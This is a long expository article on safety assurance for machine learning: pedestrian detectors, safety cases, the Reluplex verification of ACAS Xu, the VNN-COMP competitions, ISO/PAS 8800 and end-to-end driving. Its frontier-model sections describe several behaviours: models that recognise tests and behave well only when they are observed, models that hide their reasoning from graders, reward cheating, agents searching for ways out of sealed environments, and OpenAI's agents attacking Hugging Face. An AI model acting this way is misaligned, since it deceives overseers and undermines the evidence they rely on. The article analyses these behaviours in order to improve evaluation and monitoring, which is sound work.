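To test the idea, Burton and colleagues trained a small network on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs, and looked at the requirement that it detect people partly hidden by strollers or street furniture. They wanted to know whether the obvious evidence, a test set that includes partly hidden people, would expose a systematic weakness. Each layer of the network produces feature maps, grids that show where in the image a learned pattern occurs. The researchers looked for maps that responded to the lower half of the body, then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 photographs from Munich. The ten maps they present responded to the lower half in 80 to 85 percent of cases when it was visible, but in only 5 to 25 percent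 when it was covered.

The researchers conclude that the network had learned features tied to particular body parts, and that counting missed people and false detections would not have shown this.

The experiment is weaker evidence of an "undue focus on lower body" than the paper suggests. The researchers selected maps because they responded to legs, so it is unsurprising that these maps stopped responding when the legs were no longer visible. Other maps may respond to heads or arms, and the network may still detect the person through them. In the paper's illustration, the network correctly detects a woman whose lower half is covered, and mistakes a road sign for a person. The paper does not report the share of people the network misses once their legs are covered, which would settle the question. The result is a good reason to add such cases to the test set, which is how the researchers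 use it.

They then judged two kinds of evidence by four questions:

| Question about the evidence | Ordinary test set | Proof that small changes to an image leave the answer the same |
|---|---|---|
| Can it reveal faults? | Shows overall performance but may miss systematic weaknesses | Only faults of the type the engineers chose to model |
| Does it measure something relevant? | Yes, real errors on realistic images, if the test camera resembles the car's | Its connection with overall performance is unclear |
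| Is the sample representative? | It probably shares the biases of the training data, and rare cases may be missing | Complete around each chosen image, but the results depend on which images those are |
| Do the results extend to all inputs? | Only as far as the size and spread of the data allow | There was no clear method for extending them |

They concluded that existing methods gave evidence "of only limited value" for a safety case, and that the industry had not agreed on which methods to combine. They did not build a complete case for the pedestrian detector, and the requirements in the example use letters as placeholders for numbers.

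In *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, a post for the university, Burton argued that a perfect safety argument will never be possible at design time. Manufacturers therefore have to keep monitoring cars on the road, both for weaknesses in the network and for wrong assumptions about the environment. Ideally, a manufacturer would rely more on the network only as the evidence for it improved. A car might at first use its radar to stop for pedestrians and depend on the camera network only after millions of miles in which the two agreed.

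*Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023), a slide deck from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, continues this line with sections on uncertainty in the assurance argument itself and on continuous assurance. It also defines a complex system as one whose behaviour emerges from the interaction of its parts and cannot be predicted from knowledge of the parts alone. Such behaviour is a problem for any argument that gives each component its own contract. The camera, the planner and the brakes can all meet their contracts while the car does something dangerous, for instance if the planner brakes for every brief false alarm and the car behind cannot react in time.

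### Safety cases for frontier models

AI developers found safety cases attractive for much the same reason as Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, since no existing standard set out how to show that their newest systems were safe. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and a safety case is one way to do so. Development here includes training, which is a large difference from cars, because a pedestrian detector cannot hurt anyone while it is still on a training computer.

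The UK government's AI Safety Institute defines a safety case as an argument showing that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this definition in 2024 when they sketched what such arguments might look like. They stressed that the sketches were not full safety cases, which could run to hundreds of pages. They thought it was probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's safety mathematically, but they wanted an argument that others could check and that would ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, included Anthropic's promise of an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

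Habli, one of the York researchers behind the 2019 paper, also joined this debate. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) set out to rethink the foundations of frontier safety cases in light of the long use of safety cases in other safety-critical industries.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, turned to safety cases after its own tests missed failures in a model. In July 2026 its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed, during limited use by staff, in ways that evaluations before release had not captured. The company suspended access, built new evaluations from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Burton recommends this kind of monitoring during use for cars. The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.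 In August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned run would wait until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, one stage of training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines don't cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

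Several of the guidelines have counterparts in the case for the pedestrian detector. Developers should check that training tasks don't reward a model for cheating, which corresponds to the claims about training data. They should run the model in a sealed computing environment and use partly trained versions of it to search for ways out, much as Koopman and Wagner would inject faults. Monitoring software should pause a run when it detects a dangerous action, as a monitor would stop a car. Developers should keep records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter. Other guidelines have no counterpart in the detector's case and resemble procedural safeguards, such as asking staff to write down their dissent and requiring approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

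The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that the whole of it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried that the guidelines work by enumerating risks, a limitation shared by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann's five causes. If a cause is missing from the detector's list, engineers may discover the resulting errors from accidents and near misses, one car at a time, but a risk missing from OpenAI's list could do great damage the first time. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Aviation authorities likewise collect reports of near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

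Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases as a new process and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also stated that frontier models should train without live internet access, because it could not yet rely on their alignment. This is a sensible order of argument for a safety case, because engineers can inspect whether a sealed network connects to the internet, just as they can inspect a car's programmed speed limit.

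### When the system can recognise a test

Some of the safety argument for the detector does not carry over to general-purpose models, beginning with the contract. A car's context is open, but its manufacturer can narrow it, for example by allowing the system only on highways with entry and exit ramps, and can then count the objects on those highways. Users decide what a general-purpose model is for, so its developer cannot list the tasks or say how often each will occur. A definition of safety that refers to a given application in a given environment fits a model used for one job in one company much better than a model released to the public.

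The guarantee is also harder to write down for an agent than for a pedestrian detector. Six labellers looking at a photograph will nearly always agree on who is a pedestrian, though people disagree about edge cases. People may not agree on whether each of the thousands of actions an agent took over hours of work stayed within what the user wanted.

A more basic difficulty with testing is that a language model may recognise from clues in an artificial task that it is being tested. An object detector cannot do this, because it handles a photograph in the same way whether it comes from a test set or from the road. The detector may still do worse on the road because the images differ. OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds beyond which training or release cannot continue.

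The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model recognises a share q of its tests and behaves perfectly in them, and otherwise does something dangerous at a rate r. If developers run n tests and see no dangerous behaviour, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that

r < 3 / [n × (1 − q)]

| Share of tests recognised | Limit on r after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
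| None | 0.1 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 percent |
| 99 percent | about 10 percent |
| All | No limit |

More tests help only if the model does not recognise them as tests. If it does, the sample is no longer representative, in the terms of the 2019 paper, and the results don't extend to inputs outside it. The common argument that a model is safe because it failed every dangerous task has a related flaw, since the model may have recognised the tests and not tried.

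Developers therefore need to know q, which they estimate mainly from the model's written reasoning, where it may mention that a task looks like a test. If a model recognises tests without writing this down, q will look smaller than it is. For this reason the guidelines forbid showing a model's reasoning to the software that grades its work, so that training does not reward the model for hiding its thoughts. OpenAI calls the ability to detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions monitorability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that on 30 November OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass human abilities, and that the first limit depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. If they cannot, they lose their estimate of q and can no longer judge from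 a clean test record how large r might be.

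## Verifying the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

A proof covers every input in a chosen range, including rare ones that tests may miss. Amodei and colleagues praised the formal verification of the US aircraft collision-avoidance system. Eight months later, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of neural networks built for a new version of that system.

### From a table to 45 networks

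Large commercial aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. Researchers were developing a successor, ACAS X, with a variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, that advises the aircraft to turn left or right. They first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware, and then trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. The networks also give advice for situations between the table's entries, and nobody had checked that advice. Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out errors between the tested points.

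The choice of advisory depends on seven quantities. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, determine which of 45 networks to use. Each network takes the other five as inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. It calculates a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

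### Splitting a unit into two cases

The hidden units apply a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Each unit leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so in either case it follows a linear equation. The simplex method, an old algorithm, quickly determines whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. A verifier can therefore search for an input that violates a property, trying both cases wherever a unit could be in either. If it finds no such input in any combination of cases, it has proved the property.

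Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x, two hidden units u and v, and one output y:

u = max(0, x), v = max(0, −x), y = u + v

Suppose that engineers want to prove that y stays below 1.5 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. Neither u nor v can exceed 1, so y cannot exceed 2, which does not settle the question. The verifier then splits u into its two cases:

- If x ≥ 0, then u = x and v = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
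- If x ≤ 0, then u = 0 and v = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

y cannot reach 1.5 in either case, so the property holds. Splitting u also settled v, so the verifier had to check two combinations instead of four.

With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids most of the splits by letting units break the ReLU rule temporarily and then repairing them. Suppose we want to know whether y can reach 0.5 when x lies between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises y to 0.5. Since y = u + v, it raises u to 0.5 as well, which breaks the rule because the input to u is still 0. It repairs this by raising that input, and therefore x, to 0.5. The input to v becomes −0.5, so v stays at 0 and all the constraints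 hold. Reluplex has found the answer, x = 0.5, without a split.

Reluplex splits a unit only after five repairs. It also keeps tightening the limits on each value, and splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex took between 2 and 93 seconds to solve each of eight simple problems about the ACAS Xu networks. The best of five general-purpose solvers solved only three within four hours.

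### The ten properties

The researchers then checked ten properties that the system ought to have:

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
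| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |
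| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The reported times leave out the undecided cases. When Reluplex refutes a property, it also produces an input that violates it, and people have to decide what the violation means. For property 8, the network's advice on that input differed from the original table's. The researchers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to remove it by retraining. For property 2, they concluded that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The explanation is plausible, but they abandoned the requirement after 35 of 36 networks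 had failed it. In a safety case, an assessor would want an independent reason for such a change.

Reluplex also rounds its numbers because exact arithmetic would be too slow. It regularly checks the accumulated rounding error and corrects it when it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. Proving properties of the networks' advice also does not prove that aircraft will avoid each other. Other researchers had analysed a table-based version of ACAS X to find situations in which collisions cannot occur, and Katz and colleagues suggested combining that method with Reluplex.

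### System properties and local robustness

Let x stand for the five inputs and f(x) for the advisory with the lowest score. Property 6 then says

x ∈ D ⇒ f(x) = clear of conflict

Here D contains every situation in which the intruder is between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away, at least 40 degrees off the aircraft's nose, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The intruder's speed can be anything up to 1,200 feet per second, and the aircraft's can be anything from 100 to 1,200. Since the network gives only one advisory at a time, the proof also rules out a strong turn in any of these situations.

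Katz and colleagues also checked a property called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if no change of at most δ in any of the inputs alters its answer:

max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

The robustness formula does not include the correct advisory. A network that wrongly advised "clear of conflict" for an intruder 1,500 feet straight ahead would still count as robust there if it made the same error for every similar encounter.

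Even a perfect network must fail the test at some points. Suppose the right advice changes from a weak turn to "clear of conflict" at 12,000 feet, and the intruder is 12,010 feet away. If δ allows changes of 50 feet, it covers distances on both sides of 12,000 feet, so a network that gave the same advice for all of them would be wrong for some. Katz and colleagues therefore expected engineers to set an acceptable δ for each point separately.

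The Reluplex team tested five input points on one of the networks, allowing each input to change by at most δ. At the first point, Reluplex found a change that altered the advice for δ = 0.05 and proved that none existed for δ = 0.025. At another point, it proved robustness for δ = 0.1 in about four hours and for δ = 0.01 in six seconds. The second proof was faster because fewer ReLU units can switch between active and inactive in a smaller region.

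A stronger version, global robustness, requires that any two inputs within δ of each other produce scores that differ by at most ε. It compares scores instead of advisories, so a network can satisfy it even where the correct advisory changes. But the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

A system property such as property 6 also provides much of what Amodei and colleagues wanted from a contract, because its condition does not mention the training data. The aircraft's instruments can check whether the situation lies in D. The guarantee does not depend on how often each situation occurs, so the proof would still hold if a new air route made a rare kind of encounter common. Local robustness gives this protection only around the points that engineers have checked, and the aircraft will almost always encounter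 other points.

### Adversarial examples as attacks or symptoms

A network is locally robust at x if there are no adversarial examples within δ of x. How much this matters depends on why one worries about adversarial examples. Many researchers have treated them as a security problem, in which an attacker changes an image too slightly for people to notice, and have tried to make networks resist such changes.

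Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that papers on these defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They define an adversarial example more broadly, as any input an attacker designs to cause an error, and ask what real attackers would do. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but viewers do not mind if the picture is cropped or filmed from a television screen, so the attacker has no reason to make the changes invisible. A command hidden in a television advertisement could make a voice assistant unlock a house, but it would need to sound innocent only if someone was listening and the assistant did not confirm the command aloud.

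Their criticism also applies to road traffic. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or remove it, and a proof of robustness to tiny changes in brightness does not protect against either.

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann had instead treated adversarial examples as a symptom of putting weight on the wrong features, which could cause errors even if nobody attacks the car. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism does not apply to this view, because they criticize work motivated by security and accept that there are other reasons to study adversarial examples. They also note that the error on held-out test data may not reveal such failures, which worries the automotive engineers too.

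Security and accident risk call for different evidence. Security depends on the worst input an attacker could find, so a single weakness may be enough for an attack. Accident risk also depends on how often such inputs occur by chance. If camera noise produced a misleading image once in a billion frames, a camera taking 30 frames per second would record one about every 9,000 hours of driving, and the next frame would probably be fine. If a common kind of shadow misled the detector, it would be dangerous even without an attacker.

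For ACAS Xu, local robustness has a more ordinary use. Measurements of an intruder's distance and speed are never exact, and small errors in them should not change the advice.

### The reach of verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, where each tool is given a network, a property and a time limit and must find a proof or a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The 2025 competition included the ACAS Xu networks, with the first four properties extended to all 45 of them, for a total of 186 tasks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved the property in 139 tasks and refuted it in 47, which settled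 the five cases that Reluplex had left undecided. One of the three tools did not use a graphics processor.

The best tools mostly start by calculating limits on the output, as in the step above that showed y could not exceed 2. They use straight lines to bound each unit from above and below, which gives tighter limits, and run the calculation on graphics processors. They split units only when these limits do not settle the question. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had these results on four of the benchmarks:

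| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs that vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating the distance to a vehicle in generated images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 numbers that control the image | 21 of 21 |
| Recognising indoor objects when the camera moves slightly | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 colour values | 99 of 100 |
| Classifying small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 colour values | 129 of 200 |

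The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a tool can verify a network. Tools can verify networks with millions of parameters if few inputs vary or if the inputs vary very little. In the indoor task, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a camera on a moving car would shake. The photograph task was hard partly because its designers had removed the images that a simpler method could verify.

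The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the properties to be verified allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. Designers have also simplified networks to make them verifiable. The competition's vision transformers, a more recent type of image network, had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. They classified roughly 60 percent of small images correctly, and the task allowed each colour value to change by only 1/255, a single step of brightness.

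The tools can be wrong. In the photograph task, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two conflict on at least 19. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Rounding also causes disagreements, because a counterexample may violate a property on one computer but not on another. The organisers changed the rules for 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence that another tool's proof is wrong. The 2026 competition also introduced a format that can express properties of several networks at once, which global robustness requires.

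α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

### Why images have no equivalent of the aircraft properties

A verification tool needs a property to prove, however fast it is. For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away" is an inequality on one input, and engineers know from geometry and the original table what the right advice is. No such inequality on pixels separates images with a pedestrian from images without one. Researchers verifying image networks therefore usually start from a labelled photograph and check only local robustness around it.

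The allowed changes also poorly match what people consider small. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can turn a pixel at the edge of a white road marking from black to white, a change of 255 brightness steps. A proof that allows changes of only one step does not cover this shift, although Salay and Czarnecki wanted detectors to give the same answer after it.

The distance task in the table avoids the problem by placing a second network, an image generator, in front of the detector. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The tool treats the two networks as one and checks that the estimated distance stays close to the input distance. Another benchmark puts a generator in front of a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator's inputs include the aircraft's sideways position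 and heading. Six tools solved all 60 of the benchmark's tasks.

With a generator, engineers can again state properties in terms of distances and angles. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and the generator was also trained on examples. If those examples include no snow, the proof probably does not cover a snowy road.

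## ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive specification for AI

In December 2024, seven years after the Waterloo analysis, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. The 172-page document builds on ISO 26262 and the newer ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

### Why ISO kept its main standard

Spanfelner and colleagues had wanted ISO 26262 to cover functional insufficiencies, and the Waterloo researchers had wanted to change its rules on hazards and software. ISO instead kept ISO 26262 for malfunctions, wrote a separate standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, and then added the AI specification to supplement both.

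ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 instead of rewriting it. ISO 26262 also applies to brake controllers and airbags that contain no learned component, and a rewrite would have unsettled rules that work for them. BSI, the British standards body, says the AI document is meant to define safety principles compatible with the existing standards. AI also changes too quickly for fixed lists of techniques. ISO acknowledges in the document's introduction that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because of the pace of development and the variety of applications.

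*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) illustrates what each document covers, using a learned component that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. ISO 26262 covers faults in the electronics, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned estimator. SOTIF is unnecessary because the system has no complex sensors that interpret traffic. A pedestrian detector needs all three documents.

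### SOTIF and unknown scenarios

ISO published SOTIF as a specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. Engineers who apply it classify driving scenarios by whether the car handles them safely and whether the engineers know about them. When they know that a scenario is dangerous, they improve the car or restrict where it may drive. They also use test drives and simulations to look for unknown dangerous scenarios. They continue until the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptable.

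This is close to Varshney's definition of safety, in different terms. Engineers can estimate the risk from known dangerous scenarios. Unknown ones are a form of epistemic uncertainty, since engineers could discover them by looking. Finding a dangerous scenario makes the car safer only if someone acts on it, as with the hospital's test of its new scanner.

Engineers can estimate how much is missing from their list with a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. Suppose that test cars record 2,000 dangerous encounters in a million kilometres, and that 30 kinds of encounter occur exactly once. The chance that the next dangerous encounter is of a new kind is approximately

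kinds seen exactly once / all encounters = 30 / 2,000 = 1.5 percent

The cars would then meet an unlisted kind about once every 33,000 kilometres. In a year, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drove 15,000 kilometres would have about 45,000 such encounters. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that somebody recognises a dangerous encounter when it happens.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how a car can kill someone even when none of its parts is broken. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was then about 100 metres away and could have stopped in less than 30. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. Each time,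 it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's developers had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response for one second because Uber wanted to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The investigators blamed her inattention and criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators.

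The developers could have found this scenario without any test driving, since people often cross roads away from crosswalks. Finding unknown scenarios therefore depends on how carefully a company collects what other people already know.

### A hazard that ISO 26262 rates as minor

SOTIF asks engineers to set measurable targets for the risk that remains. They can start from several principles, such as that an automated function must be at least as safe as what it replaces, or that its benefits must outweigh any new risks. These principles can conflict. A car that halves total deaths but kills more cyclists satisfies the second principle, yet is harder to defend to cyclists.

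In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chip company Qualcomm describe a mistake that engineers can make because safety is divided between standards. They may assume that a component labelled QM, which needs no special safety management under ISO 26262, needs no analysis under SOTIF either. In the researchers' example, a car with hands-free motorway driving wrongly places itself on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

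They rate the possible injuries as severe, the situation as rare, and the driver as normally able to keep control. ISO 26262 labels this combination QM. SOTIF requires a further risk assessment whenever injury is possible and the situation is not generally controllable, so it covers this hazard, which ISO 26262 effectively sets aside.

### What the specification covers

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. According to ISO, it addresses dangerous behaviour from three sources. A random hardware error might flip a bit in the chip that runs the network. A systematic error might be a bug in the code that resizes camera images. An output insufficiency is an AI answer that is not good enough, such as when a detector misses a person in a wheelchair even though its hardware and code work correctly.

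ISO also proposes a causal model for tracing such errors to their origins. For example, labellers might have left wheelchair users unmarked in the training images, so the network learned to ignore them and the car would fail to brake for one. Engineers can intervene at several points, by correcting the labels, testing the network separately on wheelchair users, or adding a radar that detects any obstacle.

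The specification excludes hazard analysis for the whole car, which engineers carry out under the other standards. It assumes that they have already divided the risk allowed for the car into measurable requirements for its AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that engineers cannot yet do this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under some conditions but may ask a person to take over.

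At the centre of the specification is an assurance argument that developers write for each project, much like the safety case for a pedestrian detector. Several ideas from the researchers of 2017 to 2019 have close counterparts in the published text or in the more detailed draft that ISO circulated in August 2024:

| Earlier proposal | Counterpart in ISO/PAS 8800 or its draft |
|---|---|
| Show that training data reflect the environment | A life cycle for datasets, including a safety analysis |
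| Allow for distributional shift | Measures against distributional shift and unfamiliar data |
| Estimate a network's uncertainty | Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification |
| Check which parts of an image influenced the answer | Attention or saliency maps |
| Allow for differences between training computers and the car | Analysis of differences in the target execution environment |
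| Give reasons for trusting the evidence | "Assurance claim points" in an example argument |

Most of these counterparts are in annexes that ISO marks as informative, which means they are advice, not requirements. A manufacturer can therefore leave out saliency maps if it has other convincing evidence. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives guidance for all industries, and ISO adapted the report's general framework to road vehicles.

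### Robustness and measurable requirements

ISO/PAS 8800 takes its AI vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, except where that conflicts with safety terms. ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No car can do this, so engineers have to specify the circumstances and how much loss of performance they will accept.

Abbaspour and colleagues do this for the component that decides whether a car is on a motorway. They treat robustness as giving correct answers despite disturbed inputs. They require accuracy to fall by less than 1 percent when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres, the camera image is blurred or noisy, or there is light to moderate rain or fog. They also use reliability, meaning consistent performance over time, and fairness, meaning that accuracy differs by no more than 2 percent between, for instance,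 urban and rural roads.

"Robust learning" in the draft is narrower than the robustness to distributional change that Amodei and colleagues wanted. It covers disturbances such as blur and rain, which engineers have listed and can reproduce in tests. A new kind of road sign would be a distributional shift, which the draft's headings list separately.

For reliability, the Qualcomm researchers want at least 99 percent correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. Their component produces an answer at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours, so 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 wrong answers. The two limits agree only if 1,800 wrong answers in a row, lasting six minutes, can count as one "false classification". At 100 kilometres per hour, a car would travel 10 kilometres on the wrong road in that time.

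The researchers also suggest a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. A car that makes one false classification every ten hours at 100 kilometres per hour makes one every 1,000 kilometres. To meet the target, no more than 1 in 1,000 of these may lead to an undesired event. The driver and the car's other systems must prevent the rest from causing one, so the engineers need evidence about them too. The researchers present their figures as an illustration, but the example shows that specifying a number does not settle whether it is strict enough.

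### Data and monitoring

Developers working to ISO/PAS 8800 link each safety requirement to requirements for the data, and each data requirement back to its purpose. For example, if the car must detect wheelchair users at night, the developers must specify how many nighttime images of wheelchair users the dataset needs and from what distances. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) discusses completeness and independence, two of the properties that ISO asks developers to consider.

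Test data taken from video can easily lose its independence from the training data. Suppose a car films a pedestrian for ten seconds at 30 frames per second. If a program randomly assigns 80 percent of the 300 frames to training and the rest to testing, about 60 test frames will be almost identical to training frames. The network may score well by remembering this person. Assigning whole drives to one set or the other avoids the problem.

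After the sale, manufacturers collect data from the road, evaluate new risks and periodically reconsider the assurance argument. Abbaspour and colleagues report that a manufacturer must re-approve any modified AI system before cars use it again. This requirement is more practical than the rule Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann proposed, under which a new version had to handle every situation the old one did, but it leaves more to judgement. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* identifies speed as a main challenge, because safety evaluations have to keep pace with rapidly developing datasets.

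### The fate of the Waterloo recommendations

Salay and his colleagues at Waterloo had first asked for a broader definition of hazards that included harm from the way people and automation interact. ISO/PAS 8800 does not provide one because it leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. SOTIF covers part of the request under "foreseeable misuse", but the researchers considered that term too simple for drivers who become inattentive while using a system as instructed.

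In the hands-off example, the engineers labelled the hazard QM partly because they assumed that a driver could normally regain control. If drivers with their hands off the wheel usually could not, the hazard would be ASIL A, even with the same ratings for injury and frequency. If the situation were also one grade more common, the hazard would be ASIL B.

ISO followed the recommendation on faults in training much more closely. The specification asks developers to analyse datasets for safety problems and to justify their confidence in the software that trains the model. It also goes beyond the Waterloo proposal, which described the existing rules for analysing failures as sufficient, by including a separate clause on the safety analysis of AI systems. It classifies errors by their effect on safety, so engineers can distinguish a detector that misses people at random from one that misses all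 wheelchair users.

For functions that nobody can specify completely, Salay and colleagues at Waterloo had proposed partial specifications and, at high ASILs, mandatory fault tolerance. In ISO/PAS 8800, ISO tells developers to refine the description of possible inputs, limit output insufficiencies and set measurable thresholds. These instructions resemble the contract for a pedestrian detector more than a rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall. Redundant designs appear in an informative annex, so the specification encourages the fault tolerance that Salay and colleagues wanted to make mandatory.

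ISO largely followed the advice to state a technique's purpose instead of prescribing the technique. The main clauses begin with objectives and end with the documents that developers must produce, while examples of methods are mostly in annexes. One annex examines where the software part of ISO 26262 does not fit machine learning, much as Salay and Czarnecki had done in 2018. The disadvantage is that assessors are more likely to disagree about whether a developer has met an objective than about whether the developer ran a prescribed test.

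ISO did not adopt the fifth recommendation, against end-to-end learning. Its document is not limited to particular AI methods or vehicle functions. An annex of about three pages explains how to identify software units within neural networks, which may help engineers examine a large model in parts. This does not answer the Waterloo objection that the parts may change whenever developers retrain the network.

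### End-to-end driving on the road

Carmakers have since moved towards the design that the Waterloo researchers advised against. In early 2024 Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets with a single end-to-end network trained on video. The driver still has to supervise it. In January 2026 Nvidia presented driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that also uses an end-to-end model. The Waterloo researchers had used Nvidia's 2016 steering network as their example.

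The two companies argue for safety in different ways. Tesla publishes how many miles its cars travel between crashes and compares the figure with that of other cars. This figure measures the network and its driver together. If a network made a potentially fatal error every 10,000 miles and drivers corrected 99 of every 100, the record would show one crash per million miles, although the network alone would crash 100 times as often. The comparison also depends on whether the other cars drive on similar roads.

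Nvidia runs a conventional driving system alongside the end-to-end model as a check. This is the Waterloo safety envelope on a larger scale. As with the envelope, engineers can use familiar checking methods, but the car may brake needlessly.

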